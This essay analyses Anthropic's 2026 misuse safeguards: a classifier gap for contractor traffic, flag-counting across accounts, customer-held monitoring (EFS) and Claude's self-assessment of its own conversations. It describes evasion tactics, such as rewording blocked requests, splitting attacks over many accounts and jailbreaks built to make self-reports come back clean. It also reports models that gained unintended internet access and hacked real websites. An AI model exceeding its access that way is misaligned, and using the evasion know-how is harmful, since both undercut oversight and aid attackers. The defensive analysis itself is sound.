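Sixty-two transcripts out of 133 million exchanges is very few, but the search had limits. It covered what people wrote, so like any input classifier, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a harmful answer. Attributing the other 378 transcripts to red-teaming also doesn't rule out an attacker, because Anthropic itself said that an attacker could have taken a red-teaming job, and that attacker's transcripts would have looked like part of an exercise.

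Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, though to no higher than "low", according to a security commentator's reading in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It had published the lower rating in February, while the gap was still open. "Low" seems defensible for the eleven months the gap lasted, because an attacker would have had to join a vendor without knowing that the classifiers were off there. But the February rating assumed protection that tens of thousands of users didn't have.

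Both ratings are Anthropic's own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the document but hadn't. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosing much that it could have withheld, but doubts that it reliably notices its own gaps. In a separate case, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

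### Why an average hides a gap

A gap like this would hardly change a barrier's overall recall. Suppose a company's models handle 100 million exchanges a day and its classifiers catch 95% of the harmful ones in the traffic they check. The contractors' 133 million exchanges would make up about 0.4% of eleven months' traffic, so overall recall would fall only from 95% to 94.6%, even though the classifiers would catch nothing from an attacker working as a contractor.

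Anthropic's 2025 safety standard called for measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models for weapons. On the feedback platforms, an attacker had to overcome at most the model's own refusals. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, far more than the dozens of answers Anthropic thought a non-expert would need.

A recall figure is therefore useful only with a list of the traffic the classifier doesn't check, including traffic exempted for vetted customers.

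### Misuse spread over many requests

Even a classifier that runs on every exchange can miss misuse, because each request in a large operation may look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

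Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports on an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent given one small part of such an attack may see only a request to log in to a server and list its files.

Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, took AI access keys from a victim's software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A barrier that checks each request separately is not designed to detect that someone else has taken over a legitimate customer's account.

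In another case, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, the operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine and European defence. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and modified it until it went undetected. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the workflows. There were also attempts at biological misuse. In one, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, someone asked for help making a virus more harmful.

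The cases show that this kind of misuse happens, but not how much of it Anthropic misses, because they are the most notable of the operations it found. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models, which it connects with their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable was also on sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months, and attackers who were getting what they needed from Opus had little reason to switch.

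#### Counting flags

A hypothetical example shows what a provider gains by comparing requests. An attack takes 200 requests, each worded so innocently that the classifier flags it only 3% of the time. The classifier also flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. Blocking stops about six of the 200, and the attacker rewords those. But suppose that the system also counts flags and alerts a person when an account reaches four:

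| Account | Requests | Average number of flags | Chance of reaching four flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 200 | 0.2 | About 1 in 18,000 |
| Attacker using one account | 200 | 6 | 85% |
| Attacker using ten accounts | 20 on each | 0.6 on each | 0.3% for each |

A classifier that is nearly useless for blocking this attack becomes a good detector of it once someone counts its flags. The example overstates how well counting works because it treats flags as independent, when a virologist or a professional security tester may get four false flags in a morning.

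The attacker with ten accounts has less than a 3% chance of triggering any alert unless the provider can link the accounts. A provider therefore has to compare traffic across accounts as well as over time, which it can't do with conversations it has already deleted.

### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Many large companies had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider runs its automatic checks on each request and then discards it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping these customers' exchanges with the model for 30 days. Many banks, hospitals and law firms found this difficult because they often have rules about who may see their information.

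Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise in September, and a public beta followed in November. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They can also detect an AI agent that goes beyond what its user wanted, for example by breaking into an internal database.

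When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can feed into its existing monitoring software. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own logs. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read those conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay for storage.

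This works well against dishonest employees and people using stolen keys, since the customer wants to stop them and knows what normal use looks like. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the warnings. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should make such cases rare. The customer also has to act on the warnings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

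OpenAI made a different choice in a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August. The underlying prompts and answers stay private, but OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That should let OpenAI act against a customer that ignores the signal or is itself the problem, but customers have to accept that OpenAI learns something about activity in their accounts.

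Under EFS, Anthropic can't use the conversations to train its classifiers, which is a drawback for the rest of its barrier. OpenAI found with its moderation filter in 2022 that real misuse is valuable training data, but under EFS the misuse that one customer suffers won't directly help protect the next. Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether the system can connect two halves of an attack split between two customers' accounts, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

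Coverage is also incomplete here. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, which presumably left their traffic with only the request-by-request checks. The 30-day rule also applied only to the Mythos class, and Anthropic kept its old terms for every other model. Yet nearly all the misuse in the September report involved those other models. Most of the attackers probably didn't have zero-retention contracts, but someone who steals a key from a company with such a contract also gets zero retention.

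### Asking the model to judge its own conversation

Any system that counts flags needs a verdict on each conversation, and the better the verdicts, the fewer it needs. In October 2026, Anthropic described a way to get them from the protected model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that after each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment covers:

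- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and of what kind;
- how urgently a person should review it;
- whether Claude refused;
- the reason for the assessment, in one sentence.

The user sees none of this, and the assessment doesn't become part of the later conversation.

Self-assessment adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. A separate guard has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, but Claude can reuse its cache and only has to process the new instruction and write a few more tokens. In production, this adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news account of the work. Anthropic's January cascade added about 1%, but only a small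 share of exchanges reached its larger classifier, whereas with self-assessment Fable itself judges every conversation.

Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages. First, a stronger teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. The training loss counted only the assessment, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful conversation before it. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, for correctly identifying violations, their categories and any refusals, and for giving a priority close to the teacher's.

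#### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. Because the stronger classifier is a prompted model, the 78% measures agreement with another AI judge, not the share of all misuse that Claude detects.

Suppose that the stronger classifier finds 80% of the harmful conversations and flags no harmless ones. Self-assessment then detects at least 62% (0.78 × 0.80) of the harmful conversations, and 82% if it also catches everything the stronger classifier misses. The actual share depends on whether the two tend to miss the same conversations, which is quite likely if both are Claude models. If the stronger classifier resembles the teacher, the result partly measures how well the student learned to copy the teacher.

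There is some evidence that Claude learned more than a list of forbidden topics. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, Claude still recognised these kinds of misuse almost as well. 凤凰网 also reports a test of four model sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. This fits Mariaccia and colleagues' argument that detecting misuse is a capability, which improves as general models do.

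Harmful conversations are rare, so most flags would be false even at a 1% false positive rate. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night instead of sending each one to a person, and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

Since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other tools had missed. One API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate a large investment scam in which the scammers first win their victims' trust. These cases are better evidence than the 78%, because the rest of the barrier had not found them.

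A nightly review is still slow compared with some attacks. In one break-in described in the September report, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Self-assessment would probably not have saved that victim, but it could have shortened the three weeks in which another group used a stolen key.

### Independence or understanding

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a model tricked by a clever prompt into helping may also report that nothing was wrong. Refusal and self-assessment are therefore stacked safeguards whose failures may be strongly correlated. A small guard model understands less, but it is separate from the model the attacker has already manipulated.

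Anthropic's test of using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened supports the worry. The attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so self-assessment stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, much less than its 78% agreement with the stronger classifier might suggest. But the test doesn't show that attackers had talked Claude into clean reports. Attackers can learn from a block which request went too far and keep rewording it until it passes, and 凤凰网 gives this as the reason for the poor result.

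Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment in addition to its other classifiers and hides it from attackers, so that they get no feedback from it. The secrecy has a drawback, and the headline in 凤凰网 calls the system covert surveillance of users. Anthropic's classifiers already read every Fable conversation, but people may feel differently about a model that answers their question and then writes a report on them.

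Anthropic also expects the assessments to improve as its models do. That doesn't fully answer O'Shei, because a better judge can still share a weakness with the model it judges. Mariaccia and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that some models answer questions they themselves class as harmful. This is normally a defect, but it helps here because a model that has given a harmful answer may still describe the conversation correctly afterwards. However, the models they tested judged plain questions and known jailbreaks, and hadn't just been persuaded over a long conversation.

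Self-assessment also has an advantage over a smaller guard. The proof by Ball and colleagues that filters must fail assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects. A model that judges its own conversation can work out anything it could work out while answering. If it decoded a hidden request to answer it, the decoded meaning may already be in the cache.

The objection matters less for attackers who develop their jailbreaks on Anthropic's own service. They usually fail many times before they find a prompt that works. In those failed attempts the jailbreak hasn't worked on Claude, so Claude still reports the harmful request, along with its refusal. An attacker who needs 50 attempts could leave dozens of flags before the first success. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak leaves none of these flags, and the seller can also design the jailbreak to make Claude report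 nothing harmful.

To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish how often Claude flags a conversation in which a jailbreak has just succeeded, when the attacker gets no feedback. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that "the model cannot talk itself out of", such as limits on what an agent can access. That combination is sensible for a customer whose agents can reach its databases, whatever the flagging rate, because a limit on access still holds when a jailbreak succeeds and the model fails to flag it.
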